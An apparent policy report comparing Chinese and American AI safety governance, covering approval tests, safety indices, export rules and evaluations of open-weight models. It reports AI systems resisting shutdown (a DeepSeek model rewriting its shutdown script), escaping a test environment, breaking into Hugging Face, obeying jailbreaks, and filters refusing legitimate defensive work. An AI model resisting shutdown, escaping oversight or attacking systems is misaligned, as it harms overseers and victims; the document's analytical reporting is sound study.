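Suppose an American publisher builds a history tutor for schools on a Chinese open-weight model, and a pupil asks what happened in Beijing in June 1989. If the tutor refuses to answer, it does what Chinese reviewers would expect but gives American reviewers an example of censorship. If it describes the army's killing of protesters, it satisfies the American reviewers but could fail a Chinese test for subversive output. Better engineering cannot make one version satisfy both governments, so the developer would have to produce two versions or choose which government to satisfy.

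#### A shared belief about values in models

The two sides largely agree on how the danger works. Both believe that a model reflects the values of the people and texts that shaped it, and that it can spread those values to another country. Remler writes that language models encode ideological assumptions, and finds that models from China's main developers align more closely with the Party with each generation. Chinese military commentators argued in 2023 that Western models, trained on texts full of Western political values, could subtly influence their users. Wang Lihong of the CAC made a similar argument in September 2026, listing foreign values in training data as a security risk.

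The US government also has political requirements for the models it buys. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). The order's title, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, shows that the administration had left-wing bias in mind. Someone has to judge whether an answer about race or gender is neutral, so suppliers that want federal contracts have a reason to anticipate the current administration's view.

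The order is less restrictive than the Chinese rules, because an American company willing to lose federal customers can ignore it and still sell the same model to everyone else. The Chinese restrictions apply to services for the general public, and a developer must pass a security assessment before launch, so they have a much greater effect on what people can read. They also protect the ruling party from criticism by citizens, while Americans can use most chatbots to mock their president.

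#### Is a censored model a security risk?

American critics have a reasonable case where people rely on a model for information. Users can easily notice a refusal and ask elsewhere, but it is harder for them to notice when a summary leaves out one side of a dispute over Taiwan. If the same model is used for many news services, schoolbooks and search tools, a small bias could reach millions of people who don't know they are using a Chinese product.

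The case is weaker for much of the commercial use that the House committees investigated. A delivery company that uses a model to sort customer complaints will rarely ask it about Tiananmen Square. Developers can also retrain an open-weight model to answer questions its makers wanted it to avoid. A list of refused questions cannot show whether months of ordinary use change what people believe, which is the important question.

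Remler goes further and concludes that China's system of AI governance "is not about safety in the Western sense". The national standard offers some support for this, but TC260's Framework contradicts it. The Framework devotes pages to faulty sensors, weapons knowledge and models that deceive their testers, which suggests that the committee is not interested only in political control. Remler cites "challenges to existing social order" as one of the risks listed in version 2.0. In context, the phrase seems to refer to changes in work, childbirth and education, which also worry many Western governments, rather than to unrest.

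The positions are also reversed on disinformation. Chen put political rumours first among the risks of AI, while Defense One points out that the American intelligence assessment left disinformation out of its discussion of AI. A foreign campaign of faked videos would harm an election as easily as it would embarrass the Party, so the omission doesn't mean the United States is safe. Because of the omission, a Chinese delegation could raise the subject and find no recent American assessment to compare with its own.

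### Supply chains: two kinds of dependence

Officials in both countries fear depending on technology that only the other country can provide. TC260 is concerned about US chips and software, and the House committees are concerned about cheap Chinese models. The committees' chairmen fear that companies will build their products around these models and find them expensive to replace when the terms change.

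Chinese texts offer some evidence for the American fear. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a combination of "low-cost technology exports" and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. None of this is unusual for a software company that wants to keep its customers, but state funds help Chinese developers bear heavy losses while they win the market.

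China's dependence on American chips is a more immediate weakness than American companies' dependence on Chinese models, and Washington has already made use of it. A Chinese laboratory that loses access to new chips must train with fewer or slower ones, and its existing chips eventually wear out. An American company that loses access to Chinese models keeps any it has already downloaded. It would lose updates and later versions, which matters more as models improve, but it would have time to find a replacement.

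The two complaints have recently become more alike. The USCC's bulletin of 10 November 2026 reports that China has proposed rules to restrict exports of its own frontier models. If China adopts them, it will control access to AI for national security reasons, as it accuses the United States of doing. American officials could then reasonably cite the rules as evidence that depending on Chinese models is dangerous, and Chinese officials could reasonably reply that they had learned from American policy.

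Both countries' documents use the term "supply chain security", but the shared term is of little help here because each side tries to secure its own supply by weakening its rival's hold on it. BIS says it wants the whole world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. To Beijing, this looks like the plan to create dependence that the House committees attribute to China.

### Theft of technology: what goes in and what comes out

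The White House memo of April 2026 concerns a way to copy a strong AI model without access to its parameters. A developer sends the model a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Because American companies limit such use, Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to hide their activity, according to federal investigations cited by the House Homeland Security Committee.

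The chairmen call the result "stolen intelligence". "Stolen" describes the false accounts better than the training method, since developers everywhere use distillation, often on their own models. The committees also found that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models, so this is less clearly a simple theft.

It is uncertain how much of China's progress comes from copying. The House committees attribute much of the apparent progress to copying, but their own example of Zhipu suggests some caution. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so outsiders had little chance to collect its answers in bulk. Zhipu could have learned from other American models, but it probably also needed considerable skill of its own to match Mythos within five months.

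Copying a model by training on its answers creates a safety risk that both governments have reason to care about. The new model does not automatically learn when to refuse. If its developer leaves refusals out of the training data, it may gain much of the original model's ability with few of the safeguards. TC260 would recognise this as a defect in safety training, whether or not it agreed that the copying was theft.

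Other American complaints concern hardware. A separate report by the House's China committee, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, accuses China of acquiring chip technology through legal purchases, smuggling networks and large-scale fraud. *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026) quotes the report's claim that Beijing wants "control of the full AI stack, not just competitive applications". Chen openly calls for self-reliance in chips and software, so Chinese officials would probably accept this description of their goal and blame the export controls for making it necessary.

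Chen fears that information will be stolen from China. The Chinese ministry worries about what people type into an American laboratory's chatbot, whereas the laboratory worries about the answers they get from it. Each side could reduce its problem by cutting off the same users, which may explain why neither has shown much interest in a joint rule.

The USCC comes closer to Chen's position in its 2026 chapter on data, whose title begins "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize". It accuses China of gathering foreign information on a large scale, as Chen accuses foreign intelligence services of doing. Neither country is likely to give up spying for the sake of AI safety. They could more easily agree to protect certain things from everyone, such as the weights of a model that can attack a power grid, because a stolen copy could end up with a criminal who works for neither of them.

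## First dispute: do the Chinese guardrails bind developers?

A company cannot lawfully offer a chatbot to the public in China until the CAC has reviewed it. But most of what Chinese officials have published about loss of control is only advice, which the company can ignore. No Chinese rule now in force clearly requires a developer to test whether a model could help build a weapon or resist being shut down.

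In early November 2026 China still had no national law devoted to AI, as Caixin (2026) noted in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*. Developers' duties come mainly from general laws and departmental regulations. The main measures differ widely in force:

| Measure | Legal force | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (January 2026) | Law, but addressed to the state | Nothing directly |
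| Generative AI measures (2023) | Departmental regulation | A warning, an order to correct the fault or suspension of the service |
| Labelling rules for AI content (September 2025) | Binding, with a mandatory technical standard | Penalties under existing laws |
| National standard for generative AI (2025) | Recommended, but reviewers rely on it | Trouble getting approval |
| Supreme People's Court opinions (September 2026) | Guidance for judges | A lost lawsuit |
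| TC260's Framework 3.0 (2026) | Advice | Nothing directly |
| Industry alliance's safety commitments (December 2024) | Voluntary promise | Embarrassment |
| Scholars' draft AI laws | None | Nothing |
| NDRC's plan for an AI law (November 2026) | Announcement | Nothing yet |

### What developers already have to do

Seven departments, including the CAC, the NDRC and the education ministry, issued the generative AI measures in 2023. The measures require providers to use lawful training data, respect copyright and privacy, and keep prohibited content out of their models' output. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

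The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to that public, however capable the model is.

Their rank also limits what courts can do with them. In Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), the lawyer Zeng Lin explains that judges may use the measures to decide how careful a provider should have been, but not as the direct legal basis for deciding whether a company infringed a copyright.

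Since September 2025, AI-generated content has also needed a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. According to Procuratorate Daily, a university team in western China helped trace one cross-border fake news story in 12 hours, compared with an earlier average of 72, though that is only one case. The labeling rule is binding, but many short videos and livestreams still carry no label.

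Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law ranks highest but requires the least of developers. It commits the state to support AI research, build data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls the new clause a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. Regulators can cite it when they write narrower rules, but a company can hardly violate it because the commitments are the state's.

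The authorities do act against companies, though the known cases have little to do with frontier risks. In September 2025 police penalised a supplier of training data for processing people's faces without the required privacy assessment. In August, prosecutors in Shanghai found that a company's model would generate images of soldiers smoking, with tattoos or in revealing clothes, which the prosecutors considered damaging to the army's image.

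Courts put some pressure on developers after harm has occurred. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, a commentary in the Beijing News (2026), highlights the principle that liability should match a company's ability to control the risk. A provider need not predict every infringing answer, but must act once the injured person reports one. Victims of deepfakes can ask for an injunction before the damage spreads.

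The court's rule on evidence may matter more for safety. If a company holds the logs of an accident and refuses without good reason to produce them, judges may accept the other side's account of what the logs contain. That gives developers a reason to keep good records. But a lawsuit requires a victim, and a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory may not have harmed anyone yet.

### How a chatbot gets approved

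The 2023 measures require a security assessment and a filing from services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Chinese officials call the procedure "filing" (备案), as if the company merely informed them, but it works much like a licence. Suppose a company in Hangzhou has built a new chatbot on its own model:

1. The company tests the chatbot and its training data, using the national standard as a guide.
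2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, its instructions for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office checks the papers and puts questions to the chatbot itself.
4. The CAC's national office reviews the case and may ask for changes.
5. If the CAC is satisfied, the service receives a filing number and appears on a public list. The company can then launch it.

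Another company that merely connects its app to this approved model has an easier time, because it usually needs only a local registration.

The pass marks date from TC260's February 2024 technical document, the forerunner of the national standard. Staff check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 98% must be acceptable. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 listed risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

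Two further sets of at least 500 questions each measure refusals. The chatbot should refuse at least 95% of the first set, which it ought not to answer, and no more than 5% of the second, which includes legitimate questions about subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Without the second test, a cautious company could pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question.

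These tests measure what a chatbot says. They work fairly well for insults, factual errors and forbidden political opinions, where regulators can tolerate some failures and correct them later. A 90% pass mark would make no sense for instructions on making nerve gas, because one complete answer could be enough for a terrorist.

Asking an agent questions also can't show what it will do with a password and an internet connection. The current procedure could accept the results of a practical test on an isolated network as an additional document, but someone would first have to require the test.

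### What companies have only promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (Z.AI), signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. The companies promised to create risk management teams, have testers attack their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their systems and research frontier safety.

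The commitments set no limit on a model's capabilities, and the alliance cannot fine anyone who breaks them. The commitments are useful mainly because outsiders can compare them with what the companies publish.

That comparison is difficult because CAICT, the alliance's closest partner, reports most of its results without naming the models, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. A bank choosing between Alibaba's Qwen models and Zhipu's GLM models would want to know which two coding models CAICT rated high risk in 2025. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it removes most of the commercial pressure to improve.

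CAICT's attention to frontier risks has also varied. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included tests for a desire for power and for hostility to humanity. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an update a year later reported only on hallucinations. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that CAICT then overhauled the benchmark in February 2026 and added frontier risks. CAICT can change what this voluntary benchmark covers because no rule fixes its contents.

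### How the companies compare in practice

The best-known independent comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an outside panel assessed nine companies in six areas. The panel graded them on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F nothing. The two latest editions give these results:

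| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66, first |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28, second |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01, third |
| Meta | 1.10 | Fourth |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | Fifth or sixth |
| Z.AI | 1.12 | Fifth or sixth |
| xAI | 1.17 | F, seventh |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | F |
| Mistral | Not assessed | F |

The three leading American companies are well ahead of every Chinese one, but Alibaba and Z.AI now rank above Elon Musk's xAI. The three failing companies come from the United States, China and France.

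The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) shows more clearly where Z.AI fell short. Anthropic got a B for assessing risks and Z.AI a D+. For safety frameworks, the policies for what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous, Anthropic got a C+ and Z.AI a D-. Z.AI failed the existential safety category, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got only a D.

A year earlier, few companies anywhere had published serious tests for catastrophic risks. In the July 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute found that three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had reported substantial testing for abilities such as helping with bioterrorism or cyberattacks. The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, had not, and neither had Meta or xAI. By July 2026 all five American companies in the index had published fuller safety frameworks, though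 the institute found weaknesses in them.

An index like this scores companies partly on what they publish. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs, because they combine technical assessment with governance and transparency. A Chinese company that tests its models thoroughly but reports the results only to its regulator would score badly. DeepSeek's F is therefore strong evidence that the public cannot check its safety work, but weaker evidence that the company does none.

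American promises have also proved easy to change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The Chinese developers avoid this criticism only because they never published such thresholds.

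There are some signs of change inside Chinese companies. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has set up a separate model safety department to manage the risks of AI agents, according to an October 2026 headline in Caixin. But this is an internal arrangement that the company can reorganise whenever it likes.

### Drafts of an AI law

China has no AI law of this kind, but scholars have drafted several versions. The model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require a permit for AI on its "negative list" and only a filing for most other systems. A rival draft of March 2024, by scholars from several universities, creates a category of "critical AI". It includes foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use, and their developers would have additional safety duties. Either approach could cover a powerful model because of its characteristics, whereas the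 present rules apply only once a company offers the model to the public.

The newest drafts come from Zhejiang University. Version 1.0, released on 24 September 2026, has eight chapters and 99 articles, according to Red Star News (2026). Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) describes it as an attempt to protect users while answering companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many pre-launch procedures and heavy burdens on small firms.

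Version 2.0 followed six weeks later and concentrates on agents. The questions it addresses, according to 杨 (2026) in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, include whether a user must pay when an agent orders the wrong meal, whether asking an agent to transfer money also gives it the legal power to act for the user, and whether the user's consent is enough to let an agent enter a platform that has refused it. Courts will need answers to these questions soon, but the questions have little to do with models that copy themselves or deceive their testers.

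Zhou Hui's proposal to let the State Council suspend dangerous AI projects goes furthest on catastrophic risk. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, Zhou treats this "safety valve" as a step to take after a general AI law, and concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether China needs such a law now.

### The government's plans for legislation

The government's wording has moved back and forth since it failed to submit the draft law it had planned for 2023 and 2024. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, spoke only of speeding up research into legislation. In its plan of 11 May, the State Council called for faster "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI. On the same day, the legislature used its own plan to ask the responsible bodies to study and draft this legislation, and left the timing of any debate open.

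The NDRC was more definite on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its high-technology department, said that China would speed up a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law and create safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. According to the business newspaper 每日经济新闻, the government would regularly review its rules, change those that no longer fit, and give companies transition periods and advice on compliance. Regulatory sandboxes would have set procedures for entry, testing and exit. The paper adds that the NDRC wants departments to recognise one another's inspection results, so that companies don't have to prove the same thing several times.

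The part on disclosure is the most useful for safety. Wang said the government would push developers and operators to promptly disclose safety risks and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. If this becomes a legal duty, a lab whose agent escapes from a test would have to tell the authorities even if nobody outside had noticed. For now, "push" (推动) could equally mean that the government will issue a circular asking companies to cooperate.

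Wang gave no date for a draft and named no test that companies would have to pass. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 was therefore premature in describing the announcement as one of the world's most comprehensive systems of AI safety governance, covering companies from DeepSeek and Moonshot to Alibaba.

### Does the system protect the Party or the public?

Sceptics think the Chinese system enforces political control but only recommends protection against catastrophe. The approval tests support this view, because they cover political content most heavily and leave out loss of control. CAICT itself found that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

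People inside the industry give a similar account. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the Shanghai conference, says that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own, and that the authorities still focus mainly on information security and content. If both findings are right, the missing rule matters a great deal, because these companies will do little safety work beyond what regulators demand.

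Several company representatives partly blame Washington, arguing that its limits on chips leave them with less computing power for testing. This may be true for large experiments with agents, but it doesn't explain why a company would withhold the results of tests that need less computing power, or omit a written policy on what it would do with a dangerous model.

Calling the binding rules "political control" is too narrow, because they also protect people whose faces end up in training data, victims of deepfakes and patients who get false medical advice. A better criticism is that Chinese law covers harms regulators already know from the internet but has not yet caught up with dangers specific to very capable models.

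The more hopeful reading is based on how quickly Chinese guidance can become compulsory. Sheehan and Singer compare TC260's Framework with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk guide, and expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. They cite labelling, where companies had to comply only eight months after TC260 published its plan of standards. The rules for agents also moved quickly, as the industry ministry issued an enforceable notice on phones only six months after the general Opinions.

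TC260 may now be preparing something similar for safety. It has set up a working group on AI safety standards, WG9, and AI Safety in China expects a revised plan of standards to be among the group's first priorities. The CAC could enforce these standards without a new agency because it already reviews public chatbots before launch. As part of that review, it could ask for another report, perhaps from CAICT or the Shanghai AI Lab, on whether a model can attack a network or help make a biological weapon.

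These precedents show that the system can move fast when regulators want it to, but not that regulators want to limit frontier models. Unlike a limit on hacking ability, labels are cheap, easy to check and useful for controlling content. TC260 also left "long-term risks" out of the national standard.

Another obstacle is that departments have limited power to create new duties. The CAC could probably extend its tests of public chatbots more easily than it could regulate models that stay inside a laboratory. This is a good argument for Zhi's proposal to move filing and safety assessment from departmental regulations into a higher-ranking law. But Zhi prefers to continue with narrower laws until legislators understand the technology better, which could leave laboratory models uncovered for years.

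The sceptics' description of the rules in force is more accurate on the evidence so far, though the optimists' account of how those rules could change is plausible. American federal commitments on frontier safety, including the White House Accord of September 2026, are voluntary too. But China, unlike the United States, already requires a review before launch and could add a safety test to it.

The next version of TC260's standards plan should give an early indication of whether the guardrails bind developers. If it includes tests for dangerous abilities, it will matter whether the CAC makes them part of the filing and sets a result that a model must not exceed. We would learn more from the text of an AI law, especially from whether it covers models before public release and punishes companies that conceal incidents. The most convincing evidence would be for the CAC to delay a leading Chinese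 model because it was too good at hacking, rather than because of its output about the Party.

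## Second dispute: are open or closed models the greater danger?

The CAC can block a chatbot's release in China, but it has little control over what people abroad do with a model once its developer has published the weights. Most leading Chinese developers publish theirs. DeepSeek releases its models mainly under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them with almost no conditions, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on servers they control.

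A rule that applied to all developers would therefore burden one country's companies more. A limit on publishing weights would fall mostly on Chinese developers, and a duty to let outsiders examine a model would fall mostly on American ones. Openness also has support in Washington, where the House committees that investigated Chinese models want an American open-weight rival. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

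The safety argument against open models is that people can run them without safeguards. A developer trains a model to refuse some requests, and these refusals are part of the weights. A company that hosts the model can also add filters on its servers and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters and can also remove the refusals.

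In a recent test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The guardrails helped, but 12% is still high for a model that is supposed to let people switch it off.

### TC260's comparison

In version 3.0 of its Framework, TC260 criticizes both kinds of model. The maker of a closed model designs its safeguards alone. TC260 objects that the rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit them, users can't adjust them, and the safeguards distinguish poorly between situations. With an open model, people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy at once.

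Suppose a tester finds a question that gets a model to explain how to make nerve gas. The owner of a closed model can block the question for every user the same day. A company that published a model's weights a year ago can release a corrected version, but the old one will stay on many private computers, and the people most likely to keep it are those who want the answer.

TC260 does not say whether open or closed models are more dangerous. That is convenient for a country whose developers publish their weights and whose security officials distrust closed American models, but each criticism is fair. A good example of the one about telling situations apart appeared two months before the Framework came out.

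### How a Chinese model helped to investigate an intrusion

The example was the July break-in at Hugging Face. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, carried out the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they reached some internal datasets and several credentials.

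To work out what had happened, the investigators had to analyse large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. They first sent this material to frontier models through commercial services. The Stack quotes them as saying the requests "were blocked by the providers' safety guardrails". They then ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the attacker's data inside the company.

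The malicious code triggered the filters, which could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. A defender who has the weights doesn't have to wait for a supplier to make an exception, which is valuable while an intruder may still be in the network.

This is only one case, and it supports open models more than it supports Chinese AI. An equally good American open-weight model could have done the same job. American companies could also give verified security teams versions of their models with fewer filters, as Anthropic did for selected organisations with Mythos. But a small company might wait a long time for access, and a Chinese power company would probably never get it.

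The case also complicates the argument for open models. GLM-5.2 was useful because it would work with attack code without supervision from anyone outside Hugging Face, and a criminal would value it for the same reason.

### What American testers found

CAISI, the US testing body, has examined several Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from a user's task. With a common jailbreak, CAISI got DeepSeek to comply with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

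These figures are now out of date. They also came with a political message. In the NIST announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to read CAISI's conclusions with some care, but its later reports include results that favour Chinese developers.

CAISI published three further evaluations between May and August 2026:

| Chinese model | American models compared | Main result |
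|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the best American models |
| Z.AI's GLM-5.2 (July) | Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar to a model six months older overall, and to one four months older in hacking |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July, updated in August) | The American models best at hacking | Well behind them, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

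#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

To measure the gap, CAISI (2026) tested the models on the same tasks and gave each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. The difference between the two gives the model's odds of success, and every 200 points roughly triples those odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 points and GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

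The tests DeepSeek chose put its model only about two months behind. CAISI used nine tests. Two of them weren't public, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them. DeepSeek's advantage was price. Its model cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared them.

#### GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 came close to the best American models in mathematics but not in hacking. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 21% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Opus 4.8 scored 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

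GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. It refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when given ten tasks that involved building an attack and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. However, none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked it as an agent, which suggests that Chinese developers have made progress since 2025.

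CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals removed. Its figures measure how easily a person can misuse the model by wording a request cleverly, so they are a minimum estimate of how easily an open-weight model can be misused.

#### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was one of the largest open-weight models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The UK's AISI and the US's CAISI jointly tested its hacking abilities. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best American models did on about 20 of 41 tasks.

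The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Only one attempt in ten succeeded, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 65% of the time. A real company would be harder to attack than the simulated network, which had no active defenders and raised no alarm when an attempt failed.

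The American models were tested for hacking ability with their server-side filters switched off. That is a fair way to compare ability, but ordinary customers can't switch off those filters, while someone who runs Kimi K3 at home doesn't face them. A criminal may therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

Results like these go out of date quickly. By September, Z.AI's newest model could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 two months earlier.

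#### The incident at the British institute

In August Kimi K3 got around a test environment at the British AI Security Institute. Chinese officials could treat such a report as evidence of a real danger or as one of the false foreign test reports that Wang Lihong of the CAC complained about in September. TC260 treated the danger as real when it included escapes from test environments in the Framework.

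The incident is weak evidence against openness, because OpenAI's closed models had done something worse in July. However, after an incident OpenAI can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its servers, while Moonshot can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

### Misuse, inspection and dependence

People who argue about open models often use evidence about one problem to settle another. Hugging Face's experience provides a lot of evidence about whether a defender can rely on a supplier, but almost none about how many criminals use GLM-5.2. CAISI's hacking scores don't show whether an outsider can find a hidden fault in a closed model.

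#### Which kind is easier to misuse?

Open models are probably easier to misuse than closed models of the same ability. Hall argues in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the growing popularity of open models shows the limits of safeguards that only developers control.

The best test would have volunteers with little expertise try to break into an isolated network. One group would use an open model with its refusals removed, another a closed model with its normal filters, and a third only a search engine. Comparing how far each group got would show how much each model adds beyond a search engine.

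The danger also depends on how long an open model takes to match a closed one. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking. If operators can repair their systems in that time, publishing the weights adds fairly little danger, but a power company that needs a year is much more exposed.

#### Which kind is easier to inspect?

Open models have a clear advantage in that outsiders can repeat tests of them. CAISI's staff downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on their own servers. For the American models, they used versions with the filters switched off, which the public can't get. A Chinese laboratory could repeat the tests of GLM-5.2, but it would have to trust CAISI on many of the American results.

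A model's weights are a huge set of numbers, though, and having them doesn't reveal what the developer used for training or whether it hid a backdoor.

An experiment could measure how much access to a model's weights helps auditors find faults. Researchers would hide known faults in several models, give one team of auditors the weights and let a second team use the models only online. If the first team found many more faults, TC260's complaint about closed models would be serious. A third team could work inside the developer's offices, as some outside evaluators now do in the United States. If it found as many faults as the first team, a company could answer the complaint without publishing its weights.

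#### Which kind creates more dependence on a foreign supplier?

The owner of a closed model, or a government, can cut off a foreign customer within minutes. A customer who has downloaded a model depends on its developer mostly for later versions, so a cutoff would take longer to have an effect.

A hospital could measure its dependence by switching the model off for a week and recording what stopped working, how long a replacement took to install and how much it cost. National figures would be much harder to produce because, as the House committees found, much of American use of Chinese models is hard to track.

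Closed models will probably do worse in such a test, at least over the first year. The more serious danger from open models is misuse, and how much a new model adds to it depends on what people can already download. One that is no better at hacking than the public ones gives criminals little new. The first open model with a dangerous new ability is a greater risk, because its developer can't take it back if releasing it turns out to be a mistake.

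### Is China moving towards limits on open release?

Chinese policy has moved towards supervising open releases, but so far it has not clearly restricted them. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (July 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had spent a month talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to their best models, including some not yet released.

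Days later, Xi used the Shanghai speech to encourage open source. Some observers took this as a final decision. Webster (2026) disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, because Xi called for security and control in his next point. Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

#### The draft export rules

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The Commerce Ministry's notice (商务部, 2026) covers large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, but not technology that developers have already made public. The ministries took comments until 15 November. Until the new list takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad.

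Some entries deal directly with hacking. The ministries want to ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and to restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson justified this by citing attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control.

The rules are much looser for open source. According to Xinhua, companies that publish restricted AI technology can use automatic licences, which let them release it almost as soon as they report it. A company doesn't need a licence for a restricted model to let foreigners use it online, but installing the model on a foreign customer's computers counts as exporting technology.

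Suppose a Chinese company has a restricted model that is good at finding flaws. The company would need an export licence to install it for one bank in Brazil, and might have to wait for an official decision, but it could automatically get a licence to publish the model for everyone, including that bank. This difference makes sense if the aim is to protect trade secrets while spreading Chinese AI, but it does little to prevent misuse.

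The first results were also mild. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licences, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some models it had not yet released. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to state television as saying that companies can continue "as usual".

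Registration still gives officials advance notice of a release, which they lacked before. They could later replace the automatic licence with a real review for the most dangerous models. The ban on malicious code technology might already affect a general model that writes such code well, depending on the technical thresholds in the final list.

#### DeepSeek's own limits

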